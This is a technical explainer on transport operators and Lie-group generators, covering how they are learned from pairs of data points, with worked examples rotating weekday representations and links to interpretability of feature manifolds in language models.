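# Transport operators and Lie-group models of how features change continuously

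## What a transport operator is

A transport operator is a matrix that moves a point along a curve by an adjustable amount. For example, the point can be an image, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and the curve can be the sequence of images a camera records as it pans across a scene. Multiplying the first image by the operator gives an estimate of a later one, and a larger amount gives an image further along the pan.

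A single matrix A, called the generator, determines all of these operators. It sets the direction and speed at which each point x changes, through the equation dx/dt = Ax. The operator for an amount t is the matrix exponential exp(tA), which moves x along the resulting flow for a "time" t. *Learning transport operators for image manifolds* (Culpepper and Olshausen, 2009) gave such matrices their name in a study of how natural images change between video frames. Some papers call the generator itself the transport operator.

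The mathematics goes back to Sophus Lie in the nineteenth century. Computational neuroscientists later used it to describe how an image shifts, rotates and grows. It is now relevant to interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute, because they have repeatedly found that language models represent quantities such as dates and counts along curves.

### Activations, dictionaries and curves

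For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

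Researchers often break such vectors into parts to make sense of them. A sparse code describes an input as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field used one in 1996 for patches of natural images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a code for a model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) writes the code for an activation x as z = ReLU(xW), where W is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as zD, where the rows of D are the dictionary elements. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − zD‖² plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. Each coordinate of z is called a latent, and it always contributes the same direction, by a larger or smaller amount.

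A direction with a strength suits a feature that is more or less present, such as anger in a sentence, but is less suited to a quantity with many distinct values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They point out that giving each count from 1 to N its own dimension is wasteful, while a single dimension cannot express enough. The model instead represents the counts along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Such a curve, or the corresponding surface for a variable with two degrees of freedom, is called a feature manifold. An SAE describes the same curve in pieces, with different latents active over successive stretches of values, so a discrete and a continuous description can both be right. Whether real activations meet the strict geometric definition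 of a manifold is an open problem, and Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word partly by convention and partly in hope.

### From small steps to a finite move

The generator describes motion over an instant. Over a very short time t the point x moves to roughly x + tAx, which is (I + tA)x, where I is the identity matrix. Over longer times this formula goes wrong, because the direction Ax changes as x moves and the formula keeps using the old one. The remedy is to cut t into N equal parts and take a fresh direction after each:

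(I + (t/N)A)^N x

As N grows, this expression settles on a limit. In the expanded power the coefficient of A is always t. The coefficient of A² is N(N−1)/2 · t²/N², which tends to t²/2, and the coefficient of A³ tends to t³/6. The limit is therefore the series

exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2 + t³A³/6 + …

Rao and Ruderman derive the exponential this way in *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*, by chaining together infinitesimal changes to an image. When two transformations with the same generator are applied in sequence, their amounts add: exp(sA)exp(tA) = exp((s+t)A). Moving by 2 and then by 3 is the same as moving by 5, and moving by −t undoes moving by t. A generator estimated from small changes can therefore also produce large ones, if the estimate is good.

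Most data can change in more than one way, so Culpepper and Olshausen write A as a weighted sum of generators from a dictionary, A = c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M. Each weight, called a transformation coefficient, is the amount of its generator needed to get from one point to another. The model then represents a changing image as a starting image, which holds the content, and a list of coefficients that describe how it changes.

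### Moving Monday to Thursday

A week makes a convenient example, and not an idle one, since Bhalla and colleagues find the days arranged in a cycle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Put the seven days at equal spacing around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and the week running anticlockwise. Neighbouring days are 2π/7 radians apart, about 51.4°. The generator is

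J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). That direction is at right angles to (x, y), so a point that follows it keeps its distance from the centre and goes round. Because J² = −I, the even terms of the series add up to a cosine and the odd terms to a sine:

exp(θJ) = cos θ · I + sin θ · J = [[cos θ, −sin θ], [sin θ, cos θ]]

Three days correspond to θ = 3·(2π/7) ≈ 2.693 radians, or 154.3°, whose cosine is −0.901 and whose sine is 0.434. So

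exp(3·(2π/7)·J) ≈ [[−0.901, −0.434], [0.434, −0.901]]

Multiplying Monday, (1, 0), by this matrix picks out its first column, (−0.901, 0.434), and that is where Thursday sits.

The same example shows why the steps have to be small. A single step of I + θJ takes Monday to (1, 2.69), turning it only 69.6° and leaving it 2.87 from the centre. Ten steps reach 150.7° at a distance of 1.42, and a hundred reach 154.2° at a distance of 1.04.

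A common way to edit an activation is to add a fixed vector to it. The vector that takes Monday to Thursday is the difference between them, v = (−1.901, 0.434), but adding v to any other day doesn't move it forward three days.

| Start | Three days later | Rotation gives | Adding v gives | Distance from centre after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 |
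| Tuesday | Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−1.28, 1.22) | 1.76 |
| Friday | Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (−2.80, 0.00) | 2.80 |
| Sunday | Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−1.28, −0.35) | 1.32 |

The error is largest for Friday, which lands on the far side of the circle from Monday, nearly three radii from the centre. No other choice of v would do much better, because a circle and a shifted copy of it cross in at most two places, so at most two days can land on the circle. Adding half of v also fails, because it moves Monday to the middle of the chord, 0.22 from the centre, whereas rotating by half the angle moves it to the point on the circle midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Addition is adequate when the values lie along a straight line.

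Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, has a related problem. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) warn that a constant shift can move activations outside their usual distribution and degrade the output. Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric reason why steering with one SAE latent is often brittle. If the latent covers only a patch of a curved manifold, pushing activations along it moves them off the manifold.

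In a transformer the circle would occupy one plane among thousands of dimensions, and the generator would have to turn that plane and leave the rest alone. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (2025) constructs a matrix of this kind from two vectors that span the plane. If the vectors a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, one can take L = baᵀ − abᵀ, which turns a towards b, and the exponential has a closed form:

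exp(θL) = I + sin θ · L + (1 − cos θ) · L²

Applying exp(θL) leaves any component of the activation perpendicular to the plane unchanged. The edit would therefore change the weekday and keep the rest of the activation, provided that the circle's centre is at the plane's origin and no other feature uses the same plane.

### Groups, orbits and the order of moves

The rotations in the example form a group because one rotation followed by another is also a rotation, the bracketing of a chain of rotations doesn't affect the result, rotation by zero degrees changes nothing, and every rotation has an inverse. *Learning the Lie Groups of Visual Invariance* (Miao and Rao, 2007) makes the same point with image shifts, where the zero shift changes nothing and a shift to the right undoes an equal shift to the left. A group is a Lie group if its members also vary smoothly, so that some are arbitrarily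 close to the identity, the member that changes nothing. A mirror flip and the identity form a group with no continuous motion, because it has no members between the two.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives the standard definitions for matrix groups. The generators are the directions in which one can move away from the identity while staying in the group, and together they form its Lie algebra. Each generator A produces a one-parameter group, which consists of the matrices exp(tA) for all real t.

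The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can move it to. Monday's orbit under exp(θJ) is the whole circle, including the points between days. The centre stays fixed, so its orbit is only itself. Under all rotations of three-dimensional space, the orbit of a point away from the origin is a sphere, although a single generator can move the point only around a circle on that sphere.

With several generators, the order of moves can matter. Two matrices commute if AB = BA, and then exp(A + B) = exp(A)exp(B). *MapFormer* (2025), a transformer design for learning cognitive maps, relies on this kind of simplification to reduce a chain of moves to adding up the amount of each generator, which a computer can do in parallel. Rotations of three-dimensional space do not commute in general. A quarter turn about the z-axis leaves the point (0, 0, 1) in place, and a quarter turn about the x-axis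 then moves it to (0, −1, 0). In the opposite order, the same turns move it to (1, 0, 0). Shifting a picture and rotating it about a fixed centre also do not commute, and for such combinations Culpepper and Olshausen suggest a product of separate exponentials instead of one exponential of a sum.

### From recognising squares to learning generators

The idea grew out of the question of how an animal recognises an object whose image keeps moving and changing size. In *How We Know Universals*, Pitts and McCulloch (1947) framed this question in terms of groups. Translations move a square without changing its shape, so a nervous system that recognises squares has to respond the same way wherever the square appears. One of their two mechanisms computes a number for every transformed version of the input and averages these numbers over the group. Moving the square only reorders the terms, so the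 average doesn't change. They conceded that implementing this directly would usually take an implausible number of neurons, and proposed scanning through the transformations over time instead.

Averaging also discards the information about where the square was. A model that represents the transformation explicitly can keep that information, and researchers used Lie groups to build such models. P. C. Dodwell's 1983 article "The Lie transformation group model of visual perception" is an early example. Black and Jepson in 1996, and Rao and Ballard in 1998, modelled changes in images with the first-order formula I + tA, which holds only for small changes. Rao and Ruderman showed in 1998 that such models are special cases of the exponential model. They also treated the generator as unknown and learned it from pairs of images, one before and one after a small change, and later work on transport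 operators builds on this. Miao and Rao explain that learning the generator is appealing because some changes, such as those of a face as its expression shifts, are hard to write down as a formula.

### Other things called activation transport

Two lines of work on language models use nearly the same words for different objects. *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) fits a linear map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream several layers later, at the same token, then checks how well the map predicts the value of each SAE latent at the later layer. A good prediction suggests that the intervening layers carried the feature forward linearly, while a poor one suggests that they computed it afresh. With the tenth layer as the target, the map predicted many features well across gaps of one or four layers, but fewer across longer gaps. Each map connects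 a fixed pair of layers and has no adjustable amount t. It is used to follow a feature from layer to layer, whereas exp(tA) changes the feature's value.

Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple use the name "Activation Transport" for a steering method based on optimal transport, the theory of turning one probability distribution into another with the least total movement. They collect activations from two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, sort the values of each coordinate in both sets, and fit a linear formula ωa + β that maps the first sorted list to the second. A strength λ between 0 and 1 blends the old value with the new. The name is still used in this sense, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) builds on the same maps. Because these maps treat each coordinate separately, they can stretch and shift a set of activations but cannot rotate it, so they cannot move every weekday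 forward by three.

### The question about transformers

Some transformers have rotation operators built in. *Group Representational Position Encoding*, for example, turns a token's position in the text into an amount of rotation. It is less clear whether ordinary training produces similar operators for what the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues found one hint that it might, in attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) whose weights rotate one counting curve into line with another.

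A transformer can rotate x by a fixed angle more easily than by a variable one. A layer adds to the residual stream, and what it adds can depend on x. To rotate x by θ, a layer has to add (exp(θJ) − I)x. For a fixed θ this is a linear function of x, and Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head applies a linear function of that general form once its attention pattern is set. But if the attention weight w scales what the head adds, the result is x + w(exp(θJ) − I)x, and as w goes from 0 to 1 the point moves along the chord instead of the arc. A transformer that rotates dates by any number of days would need something more, perhaps several heads or a non-linear layer, to make the angle depend on the text.

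Transport operators may describe how a transformer shifts a feature such as a date or a count. If they do, the same matrix A accounts for the moves from Monday to Thursday and from Friday to Monday, and only t changes with the number of days. Neither finding the weekdays on a perfect circle nor successfully rotating that circle in an experiment would show that the model uses such an operator. The model could still look up each answer in a stored table of pairs and never rotate the circle in its own computation.

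## How generators are learned from before-and-after pairs

An algorithm learns a generator from pairs of points, one from before a change and one from after it. It must estimate both the matrix A and the amount t that separates the two points in each pair. Finding A would be close to ordinary regression if the amounts were known, and finding each amount would be a search over a single number if A were known. Researchers have mostly alternated between these two easier problems, and their successive algorithms differ in how large a change they can learn from, how many generators they can separate and how often they get stuck at poor solutions.

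### One generator and small changes

Rao and Ruderman started from the exponential model x₁ = exp(tA)x₀ + n, where n is Gaussian noise. They decided against learning with it directly because its error has many local minima, which are settings that beat all their close neighbours without being the best overall. Instead they trained on tiny changes, for which the first-order term is enough:

x₁ − x₀ = tAx₀ + n

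They also placed Gaussian priors on t and on the entries of A, which penalise large values. If ν² is the variance of the noise and τ² that of the prior on t, the quantity to minimise for one pair is

E = ‖x₁ − x₀ − tAx₀‖²/(2ν²) + t²/(2τ²) + a penalty on the squared entries of A

For a fixed A this is a quadratic in t, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best amount:

t = (Ax₀)·(x₁ − x₀) / (‖Ax₀‖² + ν²/τ²)

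The numerator measures how far the observed change points in the direction that the current generator predicts. Rao and Ruderman approach this value by gradient descent, then take a small step on the generator:

A ← A + α(x₁ − x₀ − tAx₀)(tx₀)ᵀ − a little shrinkage

The first bracket is the part of the change that A did not predict, and the step adjusts A to predict more of that change for inputs similar to x₀. The method estimates t quickly and from scratch for each pair, but it must change A slowly over many pairs because one pair shows only how A acts on one point.

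The learned generator can produce large changes through the exponential, but the two points in each training pair must be close together. On the circle of weekdays, rotating x₀ by θ changes it by sin θ · Jx₀ + (cos θ − 1)x₀. Only the first term lies along Jx₀, so even with the correct generator J, the linear model estimates the amount as sin θ. The estimate is 0.199 for a rotation of 0.2 radians, which Rao and Ruderman used in training, but only 0.43, or about half a day, for the 2.69 radians from Monday to Thursday. *Learning a Lie Algebra from Unlabeled Data Pairs* (2020) uses the same linearisation, with A as the weight matrix of a one-layer linear network, and also assumes small amounts.

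### Several generators at once

Miao and Rao extended the linear model to several generators, x₁ − x₀ = c₁A₁x₀ + … + c_M A_M x₀ + n. For fixed generators, the best coefficients are the least-squares solution c = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ(x₁ − x₀), where B is the matrix with columns A₁x₀ to A_M x₀. They first alternated between computing the coefficients with this formula and updating the generators with gradient steps. On images that combined six kinds of change (two shifts, rotation, scaling and two shears), this procedure had not converged after 20,000 pairs.

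They then turned to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for models with hidden variables. The alternating scheme commits to one best guess of c for each pair. EM works with the whole distribution of plausible values, which is Gaussian for this model. If P is the prior covariance of c and the noise has the same variance ν² in every pixel, its covariance and mean are

S = (BᵀB/ν² + P⁻¹)⁻¹ and m = SBᵀ(x₁ − x₀)/ν²

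The expectation step computes the averages ⟨c⟩ = m and ⟨ccᵀ⟩ = S + mmᵀ for every pair. The maximisation step then fits all the generators together by linear regression, using these averages in place of the unknown amounts. When a pair constrains c only weakly, S is large, which keeps the regression from treating an uncertain estimate as exact. The likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next, so EM converges, though perhaps only to a local optimum.

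The learning did converge, but to mixtures of the six generators. Hashimoto, Duchi and Liang (2017) describe the general ambiguity behind this in *Unsupervised Transformation Learning via Convex Relaxations*. Any invertible K × K matrix can mix K generators into K new ones, and adjusting the coefficients to compensate leaves every prediction the same. For example, the sum and difference of a shift generator and a rotation generator fit the data as well as the original two.

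Miao and Rao removed the ambiguity by adding a step to each round. They formed the total matrix c₁A₁ + … + c_M A_M for each pair and ran principal component analysis on these matrices, which finds perpendicular directions in order of variance. With that step the algorithm recovered all six generators to within 1.5%. The step requires the true generators to be perpendicular when written out as long vectors and to have different variances, because principal components with equal variance can be rotated freely. Newer methods have the same ambiguity. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) obtains generators as a matrix's singular vectors with singular value zero, and any rotation of these vectors would work equally well.

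### Learning with the full exponential

Frames of a film can differ by several pixels, too much for a first-order model. Culpepper and Olshausen therefore kept the exponential during learning as well as afterwards:

x₁ = exp(c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M)x₀ + n

Write T(c) for the exponential. Their objective for one pair is

E = ½‖x₁ − T(c)x₀‖² + (γ/2) Σ‖Ψ_m‖²_F + ζ Σ|c_m|

The first term is the squared error. The second is the Frobenius penalty, which adds up the squares of all the entries of each generator. The third is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It comes from a prior in which the probability of a coefficient falls off as exp(−ζ|c_m|), and it pushes most coefficients to zero. Learning runs in a loop:

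1. Start with M random generators.
2. Pick a pair, set all its coefficients to zero, and minimise E over c with the generators fixed.
3. Keep that c and move each generator a small step down the gradient of E.
4. Delete any generator whose norm has fallen below a threshold, and return to step 2 until the error on held-out pairs is low enough.

*MANGO* (2024), a later paper on image transformations, explains that training alternates between operators and coefficients because learning both at the same time can make it unstable.

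Both minimisations need the derivative of exp(A), where A is the weighted sum of generators. If H is a small change to A, exp(A) changes by

∫₀¹ exp(sA) H exp((1−s)A) ds

Each term in the integral follows the old flow for part of the time, applies H at one instant, and follows the old flow for the rest. The order matters because H and A need not commute. The integral becomes easy in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of A, the directions that A only stretches (possibly by a complex factor, its eigenvalue). Write A = UΛU⁻¹, with the eigenvectors as the columns of U and the eigenvalues λ on the diagonal of Λ. In these coordinates the integral multiplies each entry of H by a number of its own:

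F_αβ = (exp(λ_β) − exp(λ_α)) / (λ_β − λ_α), or exp(λ_α) if the two eigenvalues are equal

The gradient of the squared error with respect to T is R = (Tx₀ − x₁)x₀ᵀ. Passing it back through the exponential gives the gradient with respect to A:

Q = [U(F ∘ (U⁻¹RᵀU))U⁻¹]ᵀ

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The gradient for c_m is then the sum of the products of matching entries of Q and Ψ_m, plus ζ times the sign of c_m. The gradient for Ψ_m is c_mQ + γΨ_m. A single Q therefore serves the whole dictionary.

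The last formula also shows why surplus generators disappear. If a pair doesn't use Ψ_m, then c_m = 0 and only γΨ_m remains, so a step of size η multiplies the generator by (1 − ηγ). A generator that few pairs use shrinks geometrically, while the error term keeps a useful one from vanishing. When Culpepper and Olshausen gave the algorithm nine generators for points on a sphere, the norms of six fell below one millionth and the other three remained.

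### What the gradient costs

For a point with N coordinates, exp(A) has N² entries, and each depends on all N² entries of A, so there are N⁴ derivatives. Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010), in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, estimate that each takes about N² operations, for a total of about N⁶. An 11 × 11 image patch has N = 121, so computing all the derivatives once would take roughly 3 × 10¹² operations.

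Culpepper and Olshausen's formula needs far fewer, between N² and N³. But the eigenvectors of the weighted sum change whenever c changes, so the algorithm has to compute them afresh for every pair at every step. Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors avoided this by learning U and Λ directly for each generator. Every power of A has the same eigenvectors (A² = UΛ²U⁻¹, and so on), so the exponential series collapses to

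exp(cA) = U exp(cΛ) U⁻¹

where exp(cΛ) only requires exponentiating the N numbers on the diagonal. The most expensive operation left is inverting U, at about N^2.4, which is around 10⁵ for the same patch. The entries of U and Λ have to be complex, because a rotation has imaginary eigenvalues (those of J are i and −i). The restriction is that some matrices have no full set of eigenvectors. One of them shifts an image so that whatever leaves the frame is lost, and this method cannot represent it exactly.

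The N⁶ figure matters less with current software, because training needs only the gradient of a single number, the error, and not the full table of derivatives. *Nonparametric Modeling of Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) addresses the same problem in statistics and compares two exact ways to differentiate a K × K matrix exponential. Working forwards, one matrix entry at a time, takes about K⁵ operations, while working backwards from the error takes about K³ per observation. Differentiating through the eigendecomposition can also be numerically unstable, and *Linear-time inference for Gaussian Processes on one dimension* (2020) warns against it. The derivative of an eigenvector contains 1/(λ_β − λ_α), which grows without bound as two eigenvalues approach each other, whereas F stays finite.

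Connor, Fallah and Rozell (2021), in *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds*, combined automatic differentiation with a better treatment of the L1 penalty, whose slope jumps at zero. After each gradient step of size α on the squared error, they moved every coefficient towards zero by αζ, and set it to exactly zero if the move would take it past zero. Inferring the coefficients for 100 pairs took 1.67 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds for an earlier implementation.

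The size of the generator still limits these methods. *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* (2023) estimates that one forward pass through an n × n matrix exponential takes roughly n³ operations, and it reduces n by first mapping the data to a smaller space. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a single generator would have 16.8 million entries and n³ would be about 7 × 10¹⁰. A researcher studying how a transformer represents dates would therefore want to project the activations onto the few dimensions that contain the curve before fitting a generator. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) points out that a new dataset also usually requires a new optimisation, and proposes sharing the work across related problems.

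### One inference worked by hand

Cheaper gradients don't help if they lead to the wrong amount. Take Monday at x₀ = (1, 0), Thursday at x₁ = (−0.901, 0.434), and the generator A = (2π/7)J, so that the coefficient c counts days. Both points are at distance 1 from the centre, and the squared-error term works out as

E(c) = ½‖x₁ − exp(cA)x₀‖² = 1 − cos(2π(c − 3)/7)

The error is zero at c = 3, c = −4 and c = 10, because going forward three days, back four or forward ten all reach Thursday. The L1 penalty is lowest at c = 3, which has the smallest absolute value of the three. A search that starts at c = 0 and moves downhill reaches c = 3, the right answer.

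If the generator turns the plane three times as fast, the minima are only 7/3 of a day apart, and a search from zero stops at c = 0.67. This value is wrong, but it fits the pair perfectly, so we can't detect the error from the plane alone.

Most data would show it, because they change at several rates at once. When a picture shifts sideways, each of its spatial frequencies rotates in a plane of its own, and fine detail rotates faster than coarse. Suppose a point has coordinates in both the slow plane and the fast one, at distance 1 from the centre in each. Its error is the sum

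E(c) = 2 − cos(2π(c − 3)/7) − cos(6π(c − 3)/7)

| c (days) | Slow plane | Fast plane | Total error | Total after smoothing, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.22 | 3.12 | 2.07 |
| 0.78 | 1.41 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| 1.72 | 0.59 | 1.95 | 2.54 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Three days is now the only exact answer between −4 and 10, but the fast plane has added a false minimum at 0.78, separated from the true one by a ridge at 1.72. A search that starts at zero stops at 0.78. Higher frequencies would add more ridges and narrow the range of starting points that lead to 3.

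Rao and Ruderman, and later Miao and Rao, ran the search from several starting values and kept the best result. This takes a lot of computation when there are many generators, since ten starting values for each of six coefficients make a million combinations. It also works less well for large changes. Connor, Olshausen and Rozell (2023), in *Learning Internal Representations of 3D Transformations from 2D Projected Inputs*, inferred rotation and depth from moving dots, using restarts and the correct generators. Accuracy began to fall once the dots turned more than about 5° between frames, because a starting value is less likely to lead to the right answer when the true coefficients are larger.

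Hashimoto and colleagues returned to the first-order model and treated the total matrix for each pair as the unknown. With K generators, at most K of these matrices can be independent. They replaced this limit with a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. On small face images, gradient descent alone got stuck even with restarts, while the convex method followed by gradient descent reached the same low error on every sample. However, the convex method can learn only from close neighbours.

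Culpepper and Olshausen kept the large changes and blurred the images. They matched heavily blurred frames first, used the resulting coefficients as the starting point for less blurred ones, and finished with the originals. Blurring removes the fine detail that produces the fast planes. But it relies on pixels having neighbours, and the coordinates of a neural network's activation have no such layout.

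### Smoothing along the flow

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues found a form of blurring that needs no layout. Instead of applying exp(cA) for a single amount, they average the operator over a bell-shaped window of amounts with centre c and width σ:

T(c, σ) = ∫ exp(sA) · exp(−(s − c)²/(2σ²)) / (√(2π)σ) ds

In the eigenvector coordinates this splits into a separate integral for each eigenvalue λ, with the exponent λs − (s − c)²/(2σ²). Completing the square turns the exponent into

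λc + ½λ²σ² − (s − c − λσ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term is another bell curve, with a shifted centre, and it integrates to 1. What remains is exp(λc)·exp(½λ²σ²), and so

T(c, σ) = U exp(cΛ) exp(½Λ²σ²) U⁻¹

A plane that rotates at rate ω has eigenvalues iω and −iω. Their squares are both −ω², so smoothing multiplies the plane by exp(−½ω²σ²). Because the rate enters as a square, a plane that turns three times as fast has nine times the exponent. In the weekday example, a window of σ = 0.75 days shrinks the slow plane's prediction to 0.80 of its length and the fast plane's to 0.13. The last column of the table shows the effect. The false minimum has gone, and the error falls all the way from 0 to 3. Narrowing the window then brings the error at c = 3 down to zero. (For a real eigenvalue, such as that of a steady brightening, λ² is positive and the factor is greater than 1.)

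Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues minimise the error over c and σ together, rather than narrowing the window on a set schedule. The search can then leave a false minimum by widening the window, crossing the flattened ridge, and narrowing the window again. This doesn't always work. In the two-plane example, a search that begins at the false minimum with a very narrow window widens it only to about σ = 0.3 and stops with an error of 1.43. A search that begins at c = 0 with σ = 0.75 reaches three days. *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* (2022) uses a related technique when the frequency itself is unknown, letting the fitted wave decay as well as oscillate.

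### Ordered products and distance travelled

Since each generator now has its own eigenvectors, the exponential of a weighted sum no longer has a cheap formula. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues multiply separate operators in a fixed order:

T = T₁(c₁, σ₁) T₂(c₂, σ₂) … T_M(c_M, σ_M)

The rightmost operator acts first. If the operators don't commute, the coefficients needed for a given change depend on the order. The set of all such products is then usually not a group, because applying the sequence twice can give a result that no single pass can. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) gets a group from similar operators by allowing products of any length, in any order.

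In place of the L1 penalty, they penalise the distance that each operator moves the point. An operator with generator A that acts on y for an amount c moves it along a path of length

∫₀^c ‖A exp(τA)y‖ dτ ≈ |c| · ‖A exp(cA/2)y‖

for positive c. The approximation takes the speed at the midpoint of the path and multiplies it by the time. On the weekday circle the speed is constant, so the approximation is exact: going forward from Monday to Thursday costs 2.69, and going back four days costs 3.59. Like an L1 penalty, this one favours a direct path along a single generator over a longer path made of several. The complete objective, summed over all pairs, is

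E = Σ‖x₁ − Tx₀‖² + 0.005 Σ distance_k + 0.01 Σ σ_k²

where the last term was added because it sped up convergence. Learning alternates as before, first fitting c and σ for each pair, then U and Λ for all pairs.

### What sparsity settles and what stays arbitrary

A sparse penalty can separate generators that a Gaussian prior leaves mixed. Suppose every pair differs by either a shift, with generator A₁, or a rotation, with generator A₂, but never both. If the dictionary contains A₁ and A₂, a shift by t has coefficients (t, 0). If it contains (A₁ + A₂)/√2 and (A₁ − A₂)/√2, the same shift has coefficients (t/√2, t/√2). The sum of squares is t² in both cases, so a Gaussian prior penalizes them equally, and the Frobenius penalties are also equal. But the L1 penalty rises from ζt to 1.41ζt. This difference would disappear on average if every pair contained independent Gaussian amounts of both changes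 with the same spread, because the mixed and unmixed coefficients would then have the same distribution.

In their 2021 work on faces, Connor and colleagues compared sparse coefficients with dense ones. The dense version fitted pairs more closely, with an average error of 0.00028 against 0.00102. The sparse version gave better images when they doubled the coefficients to extrapolate, and its individual operators had clearer meanings. A trained network supplied the dense coefficients, however, so sparsity was not the only difference between the two versions. The penalty weight ζ also needs tuning, because every pair uses every generator if it is too small, and all the coefficients go to zero if it is too large.

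Sparsity does not determine a generator's scale. Since exp(cΨ) = exp((c/a)(aΨ)) for any non-zero a, the data determine only the product cΨ. In Culpepper and Olshausen's objective the two penalties strike a balance. Let p = |c|·‖Ψ‖_F be the size of the product. For fixed p, the total penalty (γ/2)‖Ψ‖² + ζp/‖Ψ‖ is smallest when

‖Ψ‖_F = (ζp/γ)^(1/3)

With the settings Connor and colleagues used for the sphere, ζ = 0.01 and γ = 0.0001, and with every training pair a three-day rotation, the generator would have a norm of about 7.2 and the coefficient would be about 0.53. The formula also explains why, as they warn, generators grow until training becomes unstable when γ is too small relative to ζ.

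Others fix the scale by convention. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rescale after every round so that each coefficient has a variance of 1 over the training set. They also rebalance the lengths of the eigenvectors, which could otherwise drift until U is nearly impossible to invert. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* gives every generator a Frobenius norm of 1. These conventions don't determine the sign, because reversing the signs of both c and Ψ leaves their product unchanged.

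A learned coefficient has no natural unit. If a generator fitted to a model's representations of weekdays gave a coefficient of 0.53 for Monday to Thursday, a researcher would have to divide by the known three-day gap to find that one day corresponds to about 0.18. They could then test this conversion on the other pairs, since a single generator requires the same conversion for all of them.

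## Joining operators to sparse codes

The algorithms that learn generators from pairs describe how the starting image changes but not what it contains. Sparse coding describes the content. It writes an image as I = Φα, where the columns of Φ are dictionary patterns and α holds their weights, but it doesn't record when one pattern is a moved copy of another. When a digit shifts by a few pixels, different patterns become active and the weights change in no simple way. A dictionary that covers every digit in every position needs a separate pattern for each combination.

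With an operator, the model could store each pattern once and describe its position by how far the operator moves it. The operator can act on the whole decoded pattern, on each dictionary element separately, or on the code α before decoding. The choice matters for language models because SAEs produce codes that are non-negative and mostly zero, and such codes are hard to move with a linear flow.

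### One transformation for the whole pattern

Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Images with Lie Group Transformations and Sparse Coding*, put the operator after the dictionary. Their model, Lie Group Sparse Coding, is

I = W R(s) Wᵀ Φα + n

Φα builds a pattern in a standard pose. Wᵀ gives the pattern's coordinates in L planes, R(s) rotates the coordinates within each plane, and W converts the result back into pixels. The columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector s holds the transformation coefficients, each an angle between 0 and 2π. The rotation angle in plane l is ω_l·s, where ω_l is a fixed list of whole numbers. For example, with two coefficients and ω_l = (2, 1), the angle is 2s₁ + s₂. R(s) has this form because Chau and colleagues allow only transformations that commute and eventually return to their starting point.

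The weights in α are non-negative, with an exponential prior that favours small values. The prior on s is uniform, so a large transformation is penalised no more than a small one. Training uses unlabelled, unpaired images, so the model must infer the untransformed image as well as the transformation.

### Averaging over the amount

For a fixed code, the error depends on s in a simple way. Let u_l be the part of WᵀΦα in plane l, v_l the part of WᵀI in the same plane, and δ_l the angle from u_l to v_l. Rotation preserves length, so the only part of the squared error that varies with s is −2 Σ|u_l||v_l| cos(ω_l·s − δ_l). With Gaussian noise of variance ν², the probability of s given the image and the code is therefore proportional to

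exp( Σ_l |u_l||v_l| cos(ω_l·s − δ_l) / ν² )

A sum of cosines at different rates has many peaks, which is the difficulty that the search from Monday to Thursday met in two planes. Chau and colleagues don't search. They evaluate the formula on a grid of 50 values per coefficient, or 2,500 points for two coefficients, and average the operator over the grid with these probabilities as weights. Call the average T̄. The weights α then follow the gradient

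ΦᵀT̄ᵀ(I − T̄Φα)/ν² − λ

The bracket is the part of the image that the current code does not reconstruct. T̄ᵀ turns it back to the standard pose, Φᵀ measures how well it matches each dictionary element, and λ is the sparsity penalty. This formula approximates the gradient, but Chau and colleagues found by chance that it works better than the exact one, and they have no theory of why. Part of the reason may be that T̄, like the smoothed operator of Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, shrinks the fastest planes most, so the code has to match the coarse structure first while s is still uncertain.

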